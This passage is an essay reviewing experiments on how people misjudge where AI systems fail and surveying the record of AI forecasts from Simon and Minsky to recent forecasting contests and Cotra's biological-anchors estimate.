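Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real mistakes like these. Parents had rated the two mistakes in each pair as equally useless, but one as more reasonable than the other. Dreyfuss and Raux then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful exchanges with Dewey, followed by two mistakes. One group saw the more reasonable mistake from each pair, and the other saw the less reasonable one.

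Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of these parents chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is the stronger result.

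The experiment measures a slightly different kind of projection, based on which texts seem alike to people rather than which tasks are hard. A person who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food would seem confused or careless. When Dewey did this, its matching program had simply scored the wrong question highest. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but parents who had seen five exchanges could not know that.

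Human ability is a natural starting point for someone who knows little about an AI system, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projecting from it is irrational. Judging every task separately might produce more accurate expectations, but it would take longer. Projection also does less harm when the same tasks are hard for people and AI. In software, AI fails more often at tasks that take people longer, so projection would have been a useful habit there.

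### From one question to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right, across many subjects. They call this the "human generalization function". Someone who sees a model solve college physics problems will probably expect it to manage elementary mathematics, but won't conclude anything about Japanese literature.

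When people judge a model's overall ability from a few answers, a more capable model can be less useful. Imagine a model that can do only arithmetic. Its user soon notices this, asks it 100 arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Its user sees it solve some advanced problems, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong.

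The stronger model never fails a question that the modest one can answer, but its success rate has fallen to 67%. If each wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the stronger model is worth 200 − 100*c* to its user and the modest one 100. So the user is worse off with the stronger model if *c* is greater than 1, as it probably would be for medical advice.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not revise it. The researchers therefore used a program to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates, so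 the data are better evidence of how people generalise than of how often they do.

A program trained on these judgements predicted that people would change their minds after 46% of wrong answers but only 32% of right ones. In one example, a model's correct answer to a basic question about colour made little difference to what people would expect of it on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made them more likely to revise their view. Dreyfuss and Raux's model of ability would predict this.

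The models often did not follow this pattern. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

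Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, came first for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong, but last for a user who wanted to be 99% sure. The scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program estimated people's expectations, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse for cautious users. All eight models are also now old. The calculus example is more convincing because it doesn't depend on any particular model. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

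### Expecting one general intelligence

People who see an AI system do well at one subject may also expect too much of it in others. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics in January 2023. After every 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model. The researchers matched the human and language-model partners for accuracy on each topic.

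The researchers analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats a score as depending on ability minus difficulty. People who think of a partner as having one general ability will give similar estimates for every topic, apart from differences in difficulty, while people who think of separate abilities may expect a partner to be good at art history and bad at video games.

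Participants distinguished between topics for both people and AI. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even though the actual correlations were similar. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It led participants to underestimate the AI on its best topic and overestimate it on its worst.

Participants also expected more of the AI overall. Without feedback, they thought another person would score 0.8 points higher than they had on a 12-point scale, and an AI 3 points higher. When they thought they had done badly, they lowered their estimates for other people but hardly changed them for AI. So they did not simply assume the AI would struggle wherever they had.

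Other experiments suggest that people treat AI as only partly human. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people the same sequences of eight successes and failures, and attributed them to an AI predicting share prices, a human forecaster or rolls of dice. A good record raised people's expectations most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice. After a run of successes, people expected the dice rolls to start failing, but they reacted to the AI much as they did to the human.

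People also use their own preferences to guess what an AI will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that they did this about as much for AI as for other people, but their guesses about AI were less accurate.

### Tests from 2026

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a more recent repeat of the work on easy and hard mistakes, and it did not fully confirm the earlier findings. In the study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The researchers made the tool fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Because they planted the mistakes, the result doesn't depend on how good the latest models are.

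Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The more failures they had seen, the less they bid: 27 cents on average after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But which diagrams the tool had failed on made little difference. People who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents and the others bid 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

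Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results. They did find one in a questionnaire about how useful people expected AI to be, where failures on simple diagrams lowered expectations more than failures on complex ones. Projection may therefore change what people believe without much changing what they will pay. The average bid could also hide a difference, because someone who had watched the tool fail at simple diagrams might bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones.

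The pattern of failures was also easy to spot, since the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI that fails in ways a human wouldn't, as long as they can see the pattern. For example, people rely on calculators for arithmetic and aren't troubled that calculators can't hold a conversation.

In another experiment, people expected too much from AI on easy tasks, as they had with ChatGPT's mathematics. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that people expected AI to save them an average of 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones. People expected AI to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but expected help from a highly intelligent person to speed up only five. They were therefore probably not just imagining a clever human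 assistant, although they may have been thinking of how fast an AI types.

People are not very good at predicting their own behaviour either. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost none of the participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did.

### Whether experience or expertise helps

Experience helps up to a point. In the trivia experiment, participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six rounds of feedback and slowly after that. After 16 rounds, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person, and their estimates for the AI still varied too little from topic to topic. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, more than half of the participants had found the best policy after 60 problems, but a third still gave Morgan everything.

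Watching an AI system work can make people's choices worse. In experiments from 2015, people who had seen a program make forecasts were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites these experiments and argues that practice can't fully eliminate such misjudgements.

Most of the experiments were short, and participants saw a few dozen results at most. Someone who has used the same chatbot every day for a year may have learned much more about where it fails. There is little research on this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI, found only ten that told participants during the main task how well they were doing.

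Familiarity with AI may also matter. In the diagram experiment, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, but people who followed the subject did not. Perhaps they had already heard that AI fails at odd things. Anthis and colleagues found this difference by comparing many subgroups after their main prediction had failed, however, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

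Being an expert in one's own field doesn't seem to be enough to predict what AI will get right. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Technical knowledge of AI might help more, but the evidence is indirect. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing models in human terms was common and becoming more so. This is weak evidence of projection, because a researcher can write that a model "thinks" without expecting it to fail where people fail. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model gives human-like answers in one psychology experiment, researchers may mistakenly expect it to do so in related experiments,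 as a person would.

A direct test would be to give the 414 mathematics problems to people who build language models and compare their predictions with the public's. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a similar online game in which players guess how well GPT-4 will answer various questions. Carlini suspected that most people who confidently say what language models can never do don't know what current models can do.

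### What people base their predictions on

None of these experiments shows why people project. They may judge a problem by how much effort it takes them, without realising how much of their thinking is unconscious. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants tried each problem before predicting ChatGPT's result, so they could have relied on effort. But they could also have recognised a high-school topic, or remembered which problems their classmates got wrong. Any of these would lead people to expect ChatGPT to fail the problems that most adults fail.

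The trivia experiment is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because participants' sense of how well they had done affected their predictions for AI less than their predictions for people. A better test would use problems that feel easy but that most people get wrong. People who expected an AI to solve these problems would be relying on how the problems feel, while those who expected it to fail would be relying on what they know about other people.

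The choice of tasks also matters, because these experiments had people predict performance on school mathematics and trivia, not on tasks that need the seeing, moving and common sense Minsky and Moravec wrote about, such as a robot crossing a cluttered room.

Participants were also judging existing systems, not predicting how long engineers will take to build better ones. Someone could be bad at predicting a chatbot's mistakes and still forecast AI progress well, for example by following how quickly test scores have risen.

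## Which way forecasts of AI have erred

Forecasts of AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Most famous forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s expected too much too soon, while most people who forecast AI's scores on mathematics and language tests in 2021 and 2022 expected too little. Useful household robots have repeatedly taken longer to arrive than predicted. An intuition that consistently makes AI seem easier or harder than it is could not by itself explain all these errors.

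### Simon's twenty years

The best-known failed forecast is Herbert Simon's, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Sources disagree about whether he made it in 1960 or 1965, but it failed either way. Mitchell traces the sentence to page 38 of *The New Science of Management Decision*, published in 1960, which gives a deadline of 1980. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in AGIRecord's online list of AI predictions, dates it to 1965, which gives a deadline of 1985. The later date probably comes from Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, a web page about his work, treats the two titles as one book.

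Simon's forecast looks less wild in context. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the rest of the passage, where Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage over machines in jobs that require flexibility in rough environments, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. Moravec made a similar observation almost thirty years later. Simon had a fair idea of the order in which machines would take over human work, but he was badly wrong about the speed.

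The mathematician I. J. Good made the same mistake with a more explicit argument. In 1962 he pointed out that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

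Even Moravec was too optimistic about robots. In Scientific American, he forecast that by 2010 human-sized robots with roughly the cognitive abilities of a lizard would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By then, shops were selling robot vacuum cleaners, but not a robot that could do the other chores.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made both optimistic and sceptical forecasts. In a 1961 film that Mitchell quotes, he confidently expected laboratories to produce, within 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". By then they had produced something closer to Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get down a straight corridor. But two years after the film, Shannon wrote that good machine translation would need some notion of meaning and might take some time. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated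 neural networks within a decade or two, and thought the danger of machines taking over was a long way off.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that forecast failed in the 1990s. Darrach (1970) quoted him in *Life* magazine as making a bolder forecast, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, so it probably should not count against him. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

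### Four predictions for 1967

Simon also made some predictions specific enough to check. He presented them at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, in a talk credited to him and Allen Newell. The text appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon confirmed both dates in a 1998 email headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. The predictions covered the ten years after the talk, so their deadline was November 1967.

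Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, posted an early attempt to score the list. With what has happened since, the results look like this:

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, though not in an official title match |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program proved a conjecture from the 1930s in 1996; AI solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem in 2026 |
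| A computer writes music that critics value highly | Missed by 1967; still no agreed test |
| Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | Not true in 1967 or since |

None of Simon and Newell's four predictions came true on time. Chess took 40 years instead of ten. The 1996 proof of Herbert Robbins's claim about algebra settled a question that good mathematicians had failed to answer for 60 years, but a person had thought of the claim. The Navier–Stokes result fits the prediction's wording better, but it came 59 years after the deadline. On the prediction about psychology, Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that Simon regarded programs that simulate thought as theories in the same sense as the equations of physics, a view few psychologists accepted.

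The hidden difficulty of seeing and moving doesn't explain the first two of these misses. Chess and theorem-proving are the kind of abstract task that is supposed to be easy for machines. A chess program doesn't need to see the board, yet the predicted one still arrived 30 years late.

### Forecasts that people forget

The famous forecasts came from a few people. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer, 50 years, was further in the future than in almost all later surveys. Few people would have said that computers had reached that level by 2022, so the nearly six in ten respondents who expected it within 50 years were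 too optimistic. But most respondents were far less optimistic than Simon.

The collection Grace used contained eleven other predictions from before 1980, fewer than the number of respondents to Michie's survey. Muehlhauser adds that the great majority of early AI publications don't mention timing. Some outsiders were unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704 computer with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

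*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of such forecasts as a group, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. It also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from older predictions that had already failed.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used one that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority instead of an argument or a model. Good, Moravec and several others therefore appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

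| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although there are few predictions from each. The people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to take up such work.

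The collection is a poor sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of the deadlines had also not yet passed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote, so a prediction could resemble the failed ones without being wrong. A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), has a sounder basis for its criticism of experts. It examined individual cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

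### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a forecasting contest with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One question was about MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests on which the best AI score was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought was a bold prediction.

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
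|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% (already by January) |

The first result is from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the second is from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), and the last is from *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus.

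The first miss was partly bad luck. The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the date for which the forecasters had to predict the score. If it had come out a day later, the best score on record would still have been about 7% on that date, and their forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. The next two rows show that the release date doesn't account for all their errors. Steinhardt had also paid another group, with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast the score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then.

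Forecasts for the contest's other tests were closer. AI scored 67.5% on multiple-choice exam questions, against a forecast of 57.1%, and 75.3% on recognising actions in short videos, against a forecast of 73.0%. It did worse than expected on pictures altered to fool the program, scoring 66.6% against a forecast of 70.4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. Its results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They include these probabilities for things that AI went on to do:

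| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply that the chance of all of them happening was

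0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. They were related, since a better language model does better on all of them, so this exaggerates the error. But even if they could only happen together, the chance would be no higher than 2.3%.

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their estimates of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least thirty times too high. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

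Forecasters have erred in both directions. A post published by Open Philanthropy (2023), which had commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, found no overall bias across the 69 questions with clear answers. Forecasters had expected too little progress on AI tests, but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

By 2025 some forecasters had largely caught up with AI's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, who made predictions for the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for AI's score on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for fixing software, at 88% against 80.9%, and too low for simple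 computer tasks, at 60% against 72.6%. Their biggest mistakes were about revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

### What AI researchers expected

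Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016 about particular tasks as well as AI in general. According to Future Timeline (2017), the researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026, at driving trucks by 2027 and at surgery by 2053. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared some of the survey's forecasts with what had happened:

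| Task | Forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Writing simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answering simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not yet |
| Folding laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | Not yet |

The direction of the researchers' error depended on the task. In the same survey, the same people were too pessimistic about AI's ability to write code and hold conversations, and too optimistic about its ability to do laundry.

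The researchers' forecasts for AI in general depended on the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, and a 50% chance that all human jobs would be automated within 120 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, the date for all tasks had hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. The researchers evidently thought they had been too pessimistic, though the date for all jobs was still as late as 2116.

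### Two intuitions put to the test

Before anyone had built a strong chess program, many people assumed that playing chess at the highest level required general intelligence. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed that explaining great chess would take them to the core of human thought. Because they thought chess was within reach, they concluded that intelligence must be too.

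The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter started from much the same assumption and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong by winning at chess without being able to do anything else. Assuming that two abilities go together can therefore make someone too optimistic about one or too pessimistic about the other.

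Hofstadter's view of language models changed quickly. In June 2022, in *The Economist*, he described asking GPT-3 absurd questions, such as what the record was for crossing the English Channel on foot. It answered confidently, and he concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. In an interview a year later, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought machines that could rival people were too far off to worry about. He now suspected that the human mind was less complex than he had imagined when he wrote his book.

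In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that if you push a table, the phone lying on it moves too, and that no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large the model became. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the phone. LeCun's broader claim, that language alone cannot give a machine an animal's grasp of the physical world, may still be right, and the slow progress of household robots is some evidence for it. But he had chosen this example himself as something clearly out of reach, and he seems to have underestimated how much a model can infer from things that people mention in writing without explaining.

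### Why forecasters got it wrong

The early optimists had little idea how much computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The 704 did about 12,000 additions a second. Moravec's estimate for finding edges in what one eye sees is a billion calculations a second, so the 704 would have needed

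1,000,000,000 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 83,000 seconds,

or about 23 hours, to process one second of vision. For seeing, then, ignorance about computing power is partly a result of hidden processing, because someone who could observe the work of their own retina would have known that the 704 was hopelessly slow. For chess it is a separate explanation. Everyone could see that there were too many possible moves to search, and the mistake was to think that clever rules of thumb would soon make up for slow machines.

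Computing power explains the recent underestimates less well, since the Metaculus forecasters overestimated its growth and still underestimated progress on tests. This contrast may be weaker than it looks, because some of the questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work. Forecasters seem to have misjudged what researchers could do with the computers they had. The jump on MATH, for example, came from a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text.

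Incentives explain some of the public promises. In Bellman (1958), *Letter to the Editor*, the mathematician Richard Bellman mocked Simon and Newell's list with a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions". Simon and Newell (1958) replied in their own *Letter to the Editor*, defending themselves against charges of being incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Patrick Winston, a senior researcher, later admitted that when money was short the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Companies are also tempted to exaggerate. Mitchell recalls that several carmakers promised self-driving cars by 2020, and that in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. These incentives don't explain the errors in the contests, where forecasters could win money by being accurate and still guessed too low.

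Some forecasts are too vague to score. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, and Mitchell cited this in 2021 as an example of the field's optimism. Today's AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so whether Legg was right depends on what "human level" includes. Selective memory also makes early forecasts look more optimistic than they were, because people repeat Simon's sentence and forget Michie's survey. It may be starting to make recent forecasts look more pessimistic than they were, as the surprise over the Olympiad becomes better known than the forecasts that were about right.

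### How much hidden processing explains

Some direct evidence suggests that the first AI researchers trusted introspection too much. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, most of them saw their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that they would overcome within a few years. Someone who believed that would naturally expect machines to see, move and talk fairly soon.

But Good, Simon and Moravec all gave dates that were much too early, even though they expected the abilities that people share with animals, or use in rough surroundings, to be the difficult part. A forecaster who knows that much processing is hidden can tell which tasks may take longer than they seem to, but not how many years to add.

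If people judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people, their forecasts should be too optimistic about tasks people find easy and too pessimistic about tasks people find hard. Ten of the forecasts above allow a rough check. Among tasks that most adults find easy, forecasters were too optimistic about recognising altered pictures, folding laundry and driving, but too pessimistic about recognising actions in videos and doing simple jobs on a computer. Among hard tasks, they were too pessimistic about contest problems, the Olympiad and writing algorithms, but too optimistic about chess and new theorems. Six of the ten erred in the expected direction, and chance alone would average five. The ten are also handpicked, and a different selection could easily raise or lower the count.

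The two clearest exceptions, chess and theorems, both date from 1957. Without them, the pattern fits six cases out of eight, and projecting human difficulty onto AI seems a plausible reason for the recent surprise about mathematics. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But forecasters could have made much the same predictions by starting from the best score at the time, 6.9%, and adding a bit each year, without considering how hard the problems are for people. One participant recalled that the contest's website displayed current scores next to the questions.

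## What unreliable intuition means for a forecaster

Unreliable intuition about AI is a reason for a forecaster to give a wider range of dates for when AI will be able to do a task, but it isn't enough to justify earlier or later dates. To move a date in one direction, the forecaster also has to know which way intuition errs for that kind of task, and past forecasts have erred both ways.

### From hidden work to distant dates

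People often infer that AI is far off because so much mental work is hidden. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Most of the work of seeing, moving and understanding is hidden from the person doing it.
2. Forecasters leave the hidden work out of their estimates.
3. Builders must specify the hidden work by hand.
4. So AI will take longer to build than forecasters expect.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which people usually leave out. If training can produce the hidden part, a larger hidden part may take more data and computing, but nobody has to write more rules. The second premise isn't always true either, since Good and Moravec allowed for the hidden work and still predicted dates that were too early.

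The third premise used to be true of programs that read printed text. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) recalls that at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions a second, engineers built detectors for parts of letters by hand and the programs learned very little. Once computers passed 100 million instructions a second, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. Robot programs changed similarly as they grew from a few hundred thousand bytes to tens of millions. So engineers had written the details by hand partly because their computers were slow.

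Training can supply the part of a task that our intuitions miss, but that doesn't mean AI will soon be able to do the task. Builders also need enough data and computing power, and they are more likely to have these soon for writing software than for repairing pipes.

### How much wider the range should be

Suppose a forecaster's gut feeling is that machines will be able to do a certain job in 10 years, with earlier and later dates equally likely. The forecaster is 90% sure that the true figure is between 5 and 20 years, a factor of 2 either way. Suppose also that the unreliability of intuition about AI adds a separate error. This error has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, and it is as likely to make the forecast too early as too late.

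Errors that multiply become errors that add on a logarithmic scale. If they are independent, and each follows a bell curve on that scale, the forecaster can combine them by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²) = √(0.48 + 1.21) ≈ 1.30, and e^1.30 ≈ 3.7.

The combined factor is 3.7 and not 6, because two independent errors are seldom both large in the same direction. The median stays at 10 years, and the range becomes

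10 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 2.7 years to 10 × 3.7 ≈ 37 years.

If the forecaster also knows which way intuition errs, the median moves. The last two rows below suppose that such jobs usually take one and a half times as long as people feel they will, or two-thirds as long:

| What the forecaster allows for | Median | 90% range | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut feeling only | 10 years | 5 to 20 | 5% |
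| An extra error with no known direction | 10 years | 2.7 to 37 | 19% |
| The same error, and jobs usually take longer | 15 years | 4.1 to 55 | 8% |
| The same error, and jobs usually take less time | 6.7 years | 1.8 to 24 | 36% |

A forecaster who trusts intuition less should assign more probability to both early and late arrival. Even a forecaster who moves the median back to 15 years should give a higher chance of success within five years than the original gut forecast did. Some people instead treat doubts about a forecast as a reason to believe that nothing unusual will happen soon, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* criticises as the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy".

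The factor of 3 is invented, and a forecaster whose original range already allowed for bad intuition would count the same doubt twice by applying it. Shifting the range earlier or later is harder to justify. Past forecasts were too early for household robots and too late for mathematics tests, but each record is short, and forecasters learn from their errors. By 2025 their forecasts for AI tests were roughly right on average, so correcting them for past pessimism would have made them worse.

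### Forecasts from the brain's computation

Moravec tried to replace gut feeling with a calculation. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by that number and got 10¹⁴ calculations a second. He then asked when a computer that powerful would cost about $1,000, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do one person's job. He expected this in the 2020s, based on the falling price of computing.

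The answer depends heavily on how fast computers improve. According to Moravec, an AI program in 1998 could typically use about 500 million instructions a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would happen by about 2016 if computing power doubled every year and by 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. The hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In 2024 Erdil judged that the brain has about as much raw processing power as a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, though the chip cost far more than $1,000.

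Moravec also explained why slow progress in the past need not continue. From 1960 to 1990 computers became far more powerful, but the ones AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions per second, because budgets shrank and were split among more groups.

He checked his estimate of the brain against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each:

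200,000,000 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions a second,

or about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the close match between them seemed to confirm the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. If it were one in 3,000, the same match would imply a brain a hundred times as powerful, so the check depends on the kind of guess that the calculation was supposed to replace.

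In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, produced a more elaborate version that estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, not just run one. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra made several estimates, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain, while the largest, about 10⁴⁵ operations, covered every animal brain in evolutionary history. Cotra then projected how quickly developers would reach these amounts of computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

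In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) objected that such forecasts ignore how the computation is used. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thought that brains and AI systems would use computation just as differently. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, which is the only factor Moravec could graph, and also on how much researchers know and how much computing they need given what they know.

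Yudkowsky's comparison with watts goes too far, because training with more computation has reliably produced better models. But he is right that we can't work out from a brain how much computation an AI system needs. He also has an imaginary Moravec make the good point that even a 1,000-fold error shifts the forecast date by only about ten years if computing power keeps doubling every year. An error in the growth rate can matter much more.

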